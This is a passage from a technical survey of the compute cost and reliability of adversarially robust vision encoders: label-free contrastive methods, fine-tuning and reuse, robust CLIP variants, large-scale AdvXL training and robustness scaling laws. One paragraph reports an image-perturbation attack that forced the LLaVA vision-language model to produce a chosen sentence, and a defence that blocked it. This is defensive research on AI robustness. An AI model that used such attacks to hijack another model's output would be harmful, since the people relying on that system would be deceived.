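| ACL | 14,000 | 42.8 h, A5000 | 78.87% | 39.19% |
| ACL with RCS, 20% | about 4,300 | 13.0 h, A5000 | 75.96% | 37.21% |
| DynACL with RCS, 20% | about 4,300 | 13.1 h, A5000 | 75.16% | 44.32% |
| 3SAT | about 7,700 | 14.3 h, RTX 3090 | 89.14% | 49.73% |
| DeACL | about 2,700 | 10.8 h, card not named | 80.17% | 45.31% |

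DeACL looks like the best starting point because it needs the fewest passes and its second stage uses familiar supervised settings. It takes about a quarter more passes per image than the 2,200 of a 200-epoch supervised PGD-10 run, so it removes most of the extra computation of training without labels. However, a well-chosen supervised schedule can be half as long, which would widen the gap again.

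RCS suits someone who already has a working ACL or DynACL pipeline, unless a shorter run on all the data does equally well. 3SAT would be the first choice if its accuracy proves reproducible. A trial of any method should include AutoAttack, because PGD makes several of these encoders look much more robust than they are.

### Robustness without any attack in training

Leaving out the attack would save the most computation, but ordinary label-free training doesn't make an encoder robust without it. Ghofrani and Jamshidi trained SimCLR and EMP-SSL without an attack, and both encoders scored 0% under PGD-20 at 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan et al. (2025) found that label-free models generally resist attacks better than a supervised one on ImageNet. But the advantage shrinks considerably with fine-tuning, and the supervised model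 was undefended, so doing better than it is weak evidence of robustness.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 86.81% on clean images, without using attacks at any point in training. Its encoder consists of coupled oscillators, which are rotating units that pull their neighbours towards a common direction. The encoder trains for 400 epochs to predict one view of an image from another, then for 400 more with labels, so the method is only partly label-free.

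The robustness seems to come mainly from the oscillators, which scored 64.98% without the predictive stage, while a ResNet-50 with it scored 0.17%. The robustness is also fragile. When Habibi and colleagues let each oscillator rotate in four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% but robust accuracy fell to 0.03%.

The evaluation leaves serious doubts. The oscillators start from random states, so Habibi and colleagues used a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which averages gradients over 20 random draws. This version runs only the ensemble's two gradient attacks. They ran Square Attack, a random search, separately, and it did less damage than the gradient attacks, as expected if the gradients are informative.

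Habibi and colleagues found contrary evidence in another test, where they showed the oscillator network adversarial images computed for an ordinary ResNet-50. Its accuracy fell to 70.59%, six points lower than under gradient attacks with full access to the network. An attack designed for a different network should be weaker than one with full access to the target, so the gradient attacks must have missed some adversarial examples. This is a typical sign of obfuscated gradients, and Habibi and colleagues accept that better attacks may lower the score further.

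The claimed saving also depends on which network is used for comparison. Habibi and colleagues put the training of their oscillator network at $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, 358 times fewer than for the very large, record-setting network of Bartoldson and colleagues. A small network such as ResNet-18 needs about 1.1 billion operations for one forward pass on a CIFAR-10 image, so 200 epochs of PGD-10 adversarial training take roughly $2.6 \times 10^{17}$. Training the oscillator network therefore takes about 15 times as much computation as adversarially training the ResNet-18.

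## Fine-tuning and reusing a robust encoder

Label-free pretraining takes a long time, and the most obvious way to make up for this is to use one robust encoder for several tasks, so that each new task needs only a fine-tuning run. This works only if the encoder stays robust on the new tasks, and it often loses much of its robustness.

### Three forms of fine-tuning

- **Standard linear fine-tuning** freezes the encoder and trains a linear classifier on clean images.
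- **Adversarial linear fine-tuning** also freezes the encoder but trains the classifier on attacked images. Each attack step still has to run through the whole encoder, although the encoder's weights never change.
- **Adversarial full fine-tuning** starts from the encoder's weights and trains the encoder and classifier together on attacked images.

Full fine-tuning on clean images is not an option, because it doesn't preserve the encoder's robustness.

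Fan and colleagues ran all three forms of fine-tuning for 25 epochs on CIFAR-10, using PGD-10 for the attacks and the TRADES loss for full fine-tuning. They timed two of the three forms.

| Fine-tuning | Computation per image, in forward runs | Time per epoch | Time for 25 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard linear | 1 | 5.58 s | 140 s |
| Adversarial linear | 21 | – | – |
| Adversarial full | 27 | 136.08 s | 3,402 s (57 min) |

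Full fine-tuning took 24 times as long as standard linear fine-tuning, close to the factor of 27 expected from the count. Linear fine-tuning can be even faster if the training images are not randomly cropped or flipped. The encoder's output for each image is then always the same, so one can compute it once and store it.

The next table shows what each form achieves. Accuracies are for a ResNet-18, and the robust ones are under PGD-20 at 8/255.

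| Pretraining | Standard linear, clean / robust | Adversarial linear, clean / robust | Adversarial full, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 79.77% / 44.40% | 79.06% / 46.75% | 79.86% / 49.89% |
| RoCL | 79.90% / 39.54% | 77.33% / 43.11% | 81.01% / 51.35% |
| ACL | 77.88% / 42.87% | 77.71% / 45.40% | 82.19% / 52.82% |
| AdvCL | 80.85% / 50.45% | 79.39% / 52.01% | 83.62% / 52.77% |

Adversarial linear fine-tuning usually improves robustness too little to justify its computation. It needs almost four fifths as much computation as full fine-tuning, gains only two to four points of robustness and lowers clean accuracy. The gain is even smaller under AutoAttack, where Xu and colleagues measured 1.4 points for ACL and 0.6 for DynACL. The method makes sense mainly when the encoder has to stay frozen because other tasks share it.

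For AdvCL, full fine-tuning gives higher robust accuracy than standard linear fine-tuning. The difference is 2.3 points under PGD and 7.2 points under AutoAttack, where AdvCL scores 49.77% after full fine-tuning and 42.57% after linear fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable, but that is true only under PGD.

### When reuse pays for pretraining

Suppose pretraining takes time $P$, fine-tuning takes $F$ per task and a new supervised run takes $S$. Reusing one encoder for $n$ tasks saves time when $P + nF < nS$, or

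$$n > \frac{P}{S - F}.$$

Fan and colleagues report that a supervised run takes 13,910 seconds and ACL pretraining takes 126,800. Linear fine-tuning of the pretrained encoder saves about 13,770 seconds per task compared with a supervised run, so the savings equal the pretraining time after 9.2 tasks. For ten tasks, ACL takes 128,195 seconds in total, compared with 139,100 for supervised training.

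| Pretraining | Time | First task at which reuse saves time, linear fine-tuning | The same, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 123,150 s | 9th | 12th |
| ACL | 126,800 s | 10th | 13th |
| AdvCL | 377,890 s | 28th | 36th |

On the A5000 that Xu and colleagues used, reusing an ACL encoder starts to save time over separate supervised runs at the ninth task. DynACL with coreset selection took 13.1 hours on the same GPU and a supervised run took 5.2, so reuse saves time from the third task. DeACL takes about a quarter more passes than a 200-epoch supervised run, so reuse saves computation from the second task.

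These results depend on the length of the supervised run. If it lasts 110 epochs instead of 200, which does little harm to robustness, ACL doesn't break even until the 17th task.

The break-even estimates also depend on every task having as many images as CIFAR-10. With 5,000 training images instead of 50,000, a supervised run of the same number of epochs takes a tenth of the time, and ACL breaks even only at the 93rd task. Label-free pretraining helps accuracy most when labelled images are scarce, but a new supervised run is already quick on those tasks.

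The most important assumption is that both methods produce equally robust networks. ACL with linear fine-tuning falls three points short of the supervised network on CIFAR-10 itself, and the gap can be larger on a new dataset.

### How much robustness transfers

Fan and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned them on STL-10. This should be an easy transfer, because the two datasets share nine of their ten classes. All accuracies below are measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

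| Encoder trained on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, linear | STL-10, linear | STL-10, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 42.22% | 22.26% | 33.10% |
| RoCL | 28.38% | 18.65% | 29.40% |
| ACL | 39.13% | 25.29% | 32.50% |
| AdvCL | 42.57% | 25.74% | 34.70% |

With linear fine-tuning, ACL lost 14 points and AdvCL lost 17. Luo and colleagues trained a supervised network directly on the 5,000 labelled STL-10 images and got 29.21%, so their network was probably more robust than any of the transferred encoders with linear fine-tuning. These results come from two studies, which may have prepared the images differently.

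A supervised encoder can also be reused, an option the break-even calculation does not include. The supervised CIFAR-10 encoder trained in a ninth of the time ACL took. On STL-10 it was three points less robust than ACL after linear fine-tuning and slightly more robust after full fine-tuning. For someone with one large labelled dataset and several related tasks, reusing a supervised encoder is probably worth trying before any label-free method.

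The source data also matters. AdvCL's accuracy on STL-10 under PGD-20 was 35.80% with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, 32.95% with one trained on Tiny-ImageNet and 20.51% with one trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

Labels in pretraining seem to help a great deal on larger datasets. Xu and colleagues pretrained the same wide ResNet with ACL and with supervised PGD-10, each time on a 5% coreset of ImageNet-1K. They then froze each encoder and trained a classifier on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The ACL encoder took 111.8 hours and reached 31.13% under AutoAttack, while the supervised one took 68.6 hours and reached 44.44% under PGD-20. PGD-20 is the weaker attack, but with supervised networks that usually accounts for less than the 13-point gap seen here. A supervised encoder that other researchers had trained on all the images reached 50.89%.

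### Robustness to one attack but not another

Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, found a more serious failure. They took an existing encoder, trained on ImageNet with the label-free method DINO, and made it robust with the second stage of DeACL, also on ImageNet. They froze it, trained a linear layer for each task and attacked the result in two ways, both with 20 steps at 8/255. One attack pushed the encoder's output as far as possible from its original value. The other, ordinary PGD, raised the task's loss.

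| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack on the encoder's output | Attack on the task's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72% | 55% | 3% |
| STL-10 | 97% | 83% | 23% |

An attacker only needs to move the encoder's output across the nearest class boundary, which may be a short distance away. An encoder can therefore look robust in a test that doesn't account for the task and still have almost no protection in practice.

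The same encoder did no better on tasks that need a prediction for every pixel. In segmentation, which assigns each pixel to a class, the standard overlap score fell to 0.03 or less on three datasets when the attack targeted the task. In depth estimation, the error under attack was 1.71 with DeACL and 1.79 without it. Çağatan et al. tested undefended encoders and found that the advantage of label-free training also mostly disappeared in segmentation and detection.

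Kowalczuk and colleagues blame the poor results on the mismatch between ImageNet and the test datasets, and point out that STL-10, the one partial success, comes from ImageNet. Another possible cause is the training attack, which they describe as using the original encoder, whereas DeACL attacks the encoder being trained. If their code followed that description, the new encoder was never trained against attacks aimed at it.

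In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) aim to protect every later task with a single adversarial tuning. Their method, ZePAD, combines two adversarially tuned encoders with a third trained only on clean local data, and relies on whichever is more confident. They report large gains in both clean and robust accuracy. However, they defend against attackers who know the public encoder but not the task built on it, a much weaker threat than PGD with full access. The method also requires running three encoders on every image and training the third on each user's data.

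### What robust pretraining adds before full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning trains the whole network against attacks, so robust pretraining adds less. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 and the same fine-tuning as Fan and colleagues.

| Pretraining | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
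| Supervised | 79.86% | 46.19% | 52.22% | 21.61% |
| ACL | 82.19% | 49.27% | 56.61% | 23.63% |
| AdvCL | 83.62% | 49.77% | 56.77% | 24.72% |
| DeACL | 83.95% | 50.39% | 59.86% | 25.48% |

DeACL adds about four points of robustness on each dataset, along with four points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and nearly eight on CIFAR-100. However, the baseline for the robustness gain is weak. Pan and Yao's supervised PGD run with weight averaging reached 50.49% on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network, in under two hours and without pretraining. Averaging might improve the pretrained networks too, so this doesn't prove that pretraining is useless, but averaging is a sensible first step for someone who wants a more robust CIFAR-10 classifier.

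The ImageNet-1K experiment of Xu and colleagues separates the effect of robust pretraining from that of pretraining in general. After 25 epochs of adversarial full fine-tuning, they measured these accuracies:

| Pretraining on ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, no attack | 86.63% | 49.71% | 61.33% | 25.11% |
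| ACL, random 5% of images | 84.75% | 50.12% | 59.63% | 25.46% |
| ACL, coreset of 5% | 85.23% | 52.21% | 60.25% | 28.24% |

The encoder with no adversarial pretraining has 0.01% accuracy under AutoAttack after linear fine-tuning, which keeps the encoder frozen. Full fine-tuning brings its accuracy under attack to within 2.5 points of the best ACL encoder's on CIFAR-10. Most of the final robustness therefore comes from fine-tuning. Pretraining with ACL on a random subset adds less than half a point.

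Supervised robust pretraining also improves accuracy under attack after fine-tuning. In a separate test with 30 epochs of full fine-tuning, Xu and colleagues got 51.91% accuracy under PGD-20 with an ordinary supervised ImageNet encoder and 59.68% with an adversarially trained one. Robust pretraining with coreset selection at 5% still gave 56.87% and took 68.6 hours, about as long as ordinary supervised training on all the images (66.7 hours).

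Pretraining can also save time on each task. Zhang and colleagues note that adversarial training converges much faster when it starts from robust weights. Fan and colleagues timed full fine-tuning at 57 minutes, a quarter of the time their supervised run took. If a suitable robust encoder is free to download, this saving begins with the first task.

### Making CLIP robust after training

One can make an existing encoder robust instead of pretraining a robust one. Most recent work of this kind uses CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder that give matching images and captions similar vectors. CLIP can classify images without any training on the task, which is called zero-shot classification. It compares an image's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. The original image encoder has no robustness, even at a budget of 2/255.

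TeCoA (Mao et al., 2023) trains the image encoder adversarially on ImageNet, scoring each class by the similarity between the image and the class name. This fits the encoder to ImageNet's class names and lowers its accuracy on other datasets.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, avoid this by leaving out labels and text. Their method, FARE, minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2,$$

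where $\phi_0$ is the original image encoder, which stays frozen, and $\phi$ is the new one. The new encoder learns to give an attacked image the vector that the original gave the clean one. DeACL's second stage is similar, though it pulls the attacked image towards the new encoder's own clean output. Because FARE keeps the vectors close to the originals, systems built on CLIP can swap in the new encoder with no retraining.

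FARE trains for two epochs on ImageNet with PGD-10. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that this takes about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training. Counting passes gives a similar figure. Two epochs on 1.28 million images, at 11 passes per image, take about 28 million passes, compared with 12.8 billion for CLIP's 32 epochs on 400 million images.

They tested a large CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14, on 13 datasets other than ImageNet, using two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks. The table gives average zero-shot accuracies.

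| Encoder | Training budget | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is clean accuracy, which is seven points higher at either training budget. Its half-point lead in robust accuracy at 4/255 comes almost entirely from PCAM, a two-class medical dataset on which both encoders do no better than guessing. Without PCAM, FARE averages 31.0% and TeCoA 30.9%.

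A mismatch between datasets alone probably doesn't explain the 2% accuracy that Kowalczuk and colleagues found. FARE also trains on ImageNet with an attack on the encoder's output, but on CIFAR-10 it kept 57.3% accuracy at 2/255 and 34.6% at 4/255 against attacks on the task's loss. The comparison isn't exact, because Kowalczuk and colleagues used a larger budget of 8/255. FARE's 34.6% at 4/255 is still well below the roughly 50% that a small supervised ResNet reaches on CIFAR-10 at twice the budget, so a general-purpose encoder doesn't replace a dedicated one when a single task matters.

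The FARE encoder's robustness carried over to LLaVA, which answers questions about images and uses CLIP as its encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to force LLaVA to produce a chosen sentence, using 10,000 attack steps at 4/255. All 150 attempts succeeded with the original encoder, and none succeeded with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255.

### Newer methods and their running times

Later methods mostly change the loss and keep the runs short. *AGFT* (2026) trains a smaller CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32, for ten ImageNet epochs with PGD-2, at budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. This takes 30 passes per image, compared with 22 for FARE. TeCoA originally used the same ten epochs and two steps. When Schlarmann and colleagues retrained it with two epochs and ten steps, its zero-shot robustness at 1/255 stayed at 38.2%, while clean zero-shot accuracy rose from 50.3% to 53.1%. They also changed other settings,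 so the gain in clean accuracy may not be due to the number of steps.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports running times for adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. ViT-B/16 took about 10 hours on one A100, and ViT-L/14 took about six days on four A100s, or 576 GPU-hours. The method also trains on image captions, and generating them with an 8-billion-parameter model took another ten days on two A100s, or 480 GPU-hours. That is nearly as much GPU time as fine-tuning ViT-L/14 and about 48 times as much as fine-tuning ViT-B/16, though the captions can be reused across runs. The paper also found that attacks were significantly stronger in 32-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit, so robust accuracies measured at 16 bits may be too high.

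The choice of training data may matter as much as the loss. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP on attacked web images and their captions, using CLIP's own contrastive loss. With 100,000 pairs, a ViT-B/16 reached 33.62% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255, averaged over 14 datasets, and 56.07% on clean images. Training with the same loss on ImageNet images did not improve robustness, so the gain seems to come from the web data.

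*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains one encoder with TeCoA's loss and another with FARE's, lets them learn from each other, then merges their weights. Each encoder needs its own attack, which should roughly double the computation. The gains from a new loss can be small. In LLaVA at 8/255, *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) improves on FARE by 1.8 points in captioning score and 1.4 points in question-answering accuracy.

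*Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses only a few training images per class and trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. With one image per class on ImageNet, accuracy under PGD rose from 4.73% to 21.70%, but clean accuracy fell from 70.24% to 53.14%. Training fewer weights saves memory, but each attack step still runs through the whole encoder.

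Short fine-tuning produces less robustness than larger-scale adversarial training can. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares FARE inside multimodal models with AdvXL encoders, which were adversarially trained on a much larger scale. In one test at 4/255, the model scored 40.94 with FARE and 57.82 with the best AdvXL encoder. On clean images, it scored 67.10 with FARE and 72.38 with that AdvXL encoder.

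## Budgeting for larger models and datasets

Most of the computation figures so far are for CIFAR-10, where a run takes hours or days. Larger networks, larger images and more images each multiply the computation. The biggest published runs have needed more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, and their results suggest that extra computation helps far more on some datasets than on others.

### How cost grows with network, image and dataset size

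Suppose one forward run on one image takes $F$ operations, and training uses $D$ images in total, counting an image again each time it reappears. PGD-K training then takes about

$$D \times F \times (2K+3)$$

operations, at two forward runs for each attack step and three for the weight update.

$F$ depends on both the network and the image. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so doubling an image's height and width roughly quadruples $F$. Debenedetti and colleagues give 10.5 billion operations for WideResNet-28-10 (depth 28, width 10) on a CIFAR-10 image and 77.6 billion for WideResNet-70-16. A ResNet-50 takes only about 8 billion for a full-size ImageNet photograph, so a run on tiny images can still take a lot of computation. Debenedetti and colleagues took more than 16 days on four V100s, or over 1,500 GPU-hours, to train a network for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10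 with ten-step TRADES. They call the network WideResNet-76-10, which is probably a misprint for 70-16, since 76-10 is not among the four sizes they trained.

Training time can grow more slowly than the amount of computation. Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many images as CIFAR-10 and four times as many pixels in each, so an epoch should require about eight times as much computation. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, PGD training took only 4.1 times as long (28,575 seconds instead of 6,954). Memory use rose 3.4-fold, which suggests that the network did process nearly four times as much data per image. The likely explanation is that CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 images leave part of the GPU idle. Extrapolating from a CIFAR-10 timing may therefore overestimate the time for larger images, and a short trial at the intended size is safer.

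### Supervised runs on ImageNet-1K

ImageNet-1K has 1.28 million training images, 26 times as many as CIFAR-10. Published supervised runs on it differ more than a hundredfold in GPU-hours.

| Run | Network | Hardware | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, FGSM-RS | ResNet-50 | 4 × RTX 2080 Ti | 12.1 h | 48 |
| Xu and colleagues, PGD | ResNet-50 | 4 × A5000 | 286.1 h | 1,144 |
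| Cihang Xie and colleagues (2019), PGD-30 | ResNet-152 | 128 × V100 | 52 h | 6,656 |

The ResNet-152 run took less than a fifth as long as the PGD run on ResNet-50 but used 5.8 times as many GPU-hours. That ratio is a poor measure of either run's efficiency. A ResNet-152 needs nearly three times as much arithmetic per image as a ResNet-50, and a 30-step attack needs nearly three times as much as a ten-step one. If the ResNet-50 run used ten steps, these differences together would explain a factor of about eight. The GPUs also differ in speed, and 128 of them lose more time exchanging gradients than four do. Image size needs checking too, since Xu and colleagues shrank ImageNet to 32 × 32 pixels for their wide ResNet.

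The models also differ in robustness. Xie and colleagues trained against perturbations of up to 16/255, while Wong and colleagues' 48 GPU-hours of training gave 43% robust accuracy at only 2/255. Most ImageNet studies now use 4/255, and many shorten the attack. *Generalist++* (2025), for example, takes three PGD steps instead of ten, which cuts the passes per image from 11 to 4. It also doubles the number of epochs to make sure training converges, so it keeps only part of the saving.

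### AdvXL: training on billions of images

The largest run with a published compute figure comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Their method, AdvXL, trains vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches as a sequence. It has two stages:

1. A long pretraining stage uses small images, usually 112 × 112 pixels, and an attack of one or two steps.
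2. A short fine-tuning stage uses 224 × 224 images and PGD-3.

Halving the height and width of pretraining images leaves a quarter of the patches, so each image takes a quarter of the computation. In a test on ImageNet-1K, this lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5% and clean accuracy from 75.5% to 73.0%. The saving over pretraining and fine-tuning together is about 60%, not the 75% that Wang and colleagues give, which is true only of pretraining. Their 20 fine-tuning epochs have four times as many patches per image and twice as many passes, so they take almost as much computation as 160 of the 200 pretraining epochs at the smaller size.

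Pretraining with a weaker, one-step attack took half the computation of a three-step attack, and both led to 52.5% robust accuracy after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the network reached only 39.3%.

The next table shows what larger networks and datasets added. Robust accuracy is under PGD-20 at 4/255.

| Network | Data added to ImageNet-1K | Pretraining images, with repeats | Compute, in units of $10^{19}$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
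|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | – | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | – | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
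| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

A larger network was worth the extra compute only when it had more training images. On ImageNet-1K alone, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the compute and added 0.2 points of robustness. Switching to the more varied ImageNet-21K added 1.4 points without increasing training compute.

The biggest network, ViT-g/14, has about a billion parameters and reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous best. Wang and colleagues estimate that training it took $6.3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, about 12 times as many as the previous best model, and that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times more.

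Wang and colleagues' compute figures are not comparable with the counts used elsewhere. They are consistent with counting each pass as a single forward run, and a multiplication and an addition together as one operation. For ViT-B/16, this method gives $4.9 \times 10^{18}$, which matches the 0.5 in the table. Bartoldson and colleagues also count the backward runs, and they count multiplications and additions separately. By their method, the ViT-g/14 run takes roughly $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations. A data-centre GPU that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 8,000 hours, or roughly 330 days. Wang and colleagues mention thousands of GPU-days for training at this scale, so a budget based on ideal speeds could be far too low.

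### Training on generated images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and robust overfitting limits how long a network can usefully train on them. Since 2021, the best results have come from adding images made by a generative model. The generator is trained on the CIFAR-10 training set and can then produce any number of new labelled images. It is now usually a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps.

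Generated images allow longer training because robust overfitting depends on repetition, and training rarely repeats a generated image. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their record network on 500 million images, equivalent to 10,000 epochs of CIFAR-10. Seven of every eight were generated images, drawn from a pool of 300 million distinct ones, and the rest were real. They trained another network only on generated images, using each once, and it still reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.27% on clean images.

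The CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench shows how much generated images have added. All figures are for 8/255, under AutoAttack or a slightly stronger test.

| Year | Generated images | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | – | 57.14% |
| 2021 | 1 million | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 100 million | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 20 million (28-10) or 50 million (70-16) | 67.31% | 70.69% |

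The 100-million-image results come from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021). The 2023 networks scored about four points higher with fewer images, probably in large part because diffusion models had improved, though the training recipes also differ. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) gives more direct evidence that image quality matters. It sorted six million generated images into ten groups by how easily a classifier could tell them from real ones, then trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy differed by up to four points between the most and least realistic groups.

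Networks can still overfit when trained on generated images. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) saw the loss oscillate and the network overfit on ImageNet, and had to change their training to limit this.

### What the images cost

Debenedetti and colleagues call the computation for generating images negligible and leave it out of their totals. This is reasonable in their case because they used one million existing generated images and trained on up to 20 million images per run, so each generated image was reused many times.

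The same assumption fails when training uses each image only once or twice. The best diffusion model of Bartoldson and colleagues takes 20 steps per image, which requires at least 20 forward runs of the generator, or about 39 with the common samplers that run it twice per step. Training on the image once with ten-step TRADES takes 27 forward runs of the classifier. If the two networks are similar in size, generating an image therefore takes about as much computation as training on it once. For a small classifier such as a ResNet-18, generation could easily take several times more. The published $10^{21}$ operations for the record run cover only training.

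A set of generated images can be reused for any number of training runs, so sharing it saves others from generating their own. Someone who can download a suitable set only needs to store it, and 300 million uncompressed images at CIFAR-10 resolution take up about 0.9 terabytes. A new dataset also needs its own generator, which takes additional compute to train.

### Debenedetti's law: accuracy from compute alone

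A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts performance from the resources used. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, which took more than 10,000 GPU-hours. They varied the network size, the loss (plain PGD or TRADES), the number of attack steps (from 1 to 10), the activation function and the length of the run. Some runs added a million generated images. They divided the runs into 19 ranges by compute, kept the most robust network in each and fitted

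$$\text{AutoAttack accuracy (\%)} = 50.86 \times C^{\,0.01},$$

where $C$ is the training compute. The paper calls the unit FLOPs, but single operations would give far too high an accuracy, so the fit must use a larger unit. Ratios don't depend on the unit. Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or 1.023, which would raise a network from 60% to 61.4%.

Carbon emissions scale with compute to the power of 0.95, so ten times the compute causes about nine times the emissions. Electricity is a small part of the total cost. If each V100 in the 16-day run drew 300 watts, the run used about 730 kilowatt-hours including cooling, which is less than $90 at the paper's price of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour.

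The law underpredicted a later result. The largest run in the study took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations, and the record run of Bartoldson and colleagues took 34 times as many. Extrapolated from the study's best network, which reached 60.14%, the law predicts 62.3% for the record run, which reached 73.71%.

The law failed because it describes only one way of using compute. Debenedetti and colleagues scaled up networks, attacks and epochs but never used more than a million generated images. They noticed that runs with generated images improved faster with compute, and called for more work on extra data. Their networks also fell short of earlier results from the same recipe. One setup reached only 59.92%, although *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* had reported 63.58% for it and they had checked their code and settings carefully. A budget based on a published recipe should allow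 for a similar shortfall.

### Bartoldson's law: network size, images and image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues treated the amount and quality of the data as separate variables. They trained eight wide ResNets, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images, almost always showing each image once. All runs used TRADES with ten steps at 8/255.

They measured image quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where 0 is perfect. By changing the generator and its number of steps, they made seven kinds of data with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. The second of their three fitting methods gives the test loss for a network of $N$ parameters and $D$ training images as

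$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the number of images grows. Nothing but better images reduces the last term. A straight line then converts the loss to robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

The record network is a good test of the formula because Bartoldson and colleagues didn't use it in the fit. It has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images with an FID of about 1.65. The formula's three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, which add up to a loss of 0.695, corresponding to an accuracy of 73.6%. AutoAttack scores run about a point lower than this PGD attack, so the formula predicts 72.6% on AutoAttack. The measured AutoAttack accuracy is 73.71%, about a point higher, perhaps because the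 run also included real images.

The same formula shows which improvements would help most:

| Change to the record run | Predicted accuracy, PGD-40 |
|---|---|
| None | 73.6% |
| Ten times the compute, divided optimally | 76.1% |
| Perfect generated images (FID 0), same compute | 78.0% |
| Unlimited compute, same generator | 83.7% |
| Unlimited compute and perfect images | 89.8% |

Ten times the compute would add only 2.5 points, not much more than the older law predicts. Perfect images would add more without any extra training. These predictions get less reliable further from the data, and the last row depends heavily on the fitted constant 0.48. In another of the paper's fits, the constant is 0.52, which would lower the ceiling to about 87%.

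### Dividing a compute budget

Bartoldson and colleagues found that total compute for these networks is close to $7822\,ND$ operations, compared with the usual $6ND$ for language models. The constant is larger because the attack multiplies the compute per iteration by nine and because a convolutional network reuses each weight at many positions in the image.

The number of parameters $N$ that minimises the loss for a given compute budget grows as compute to the power 0.49, and the optimal number of images $D$ grows as compute to the power 0.51. Ten times the compute should therefore go into a network about three times as large, trained on about three times as many images. With the best generator, the optimum for a budget of $2 \times 10^{20}$ operations is roughly 90 million parameters and 280 million images.

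Earlier record-setting networks were too large for the number of images they trained on, so Bartoldson and colleagues could beat one of them with a network a third of its size. An even smaller network can make sense when many people will use it. Halving the optimal size and compensating with more training images takes only about 10% more computation, and the finished network classifies each image faster.

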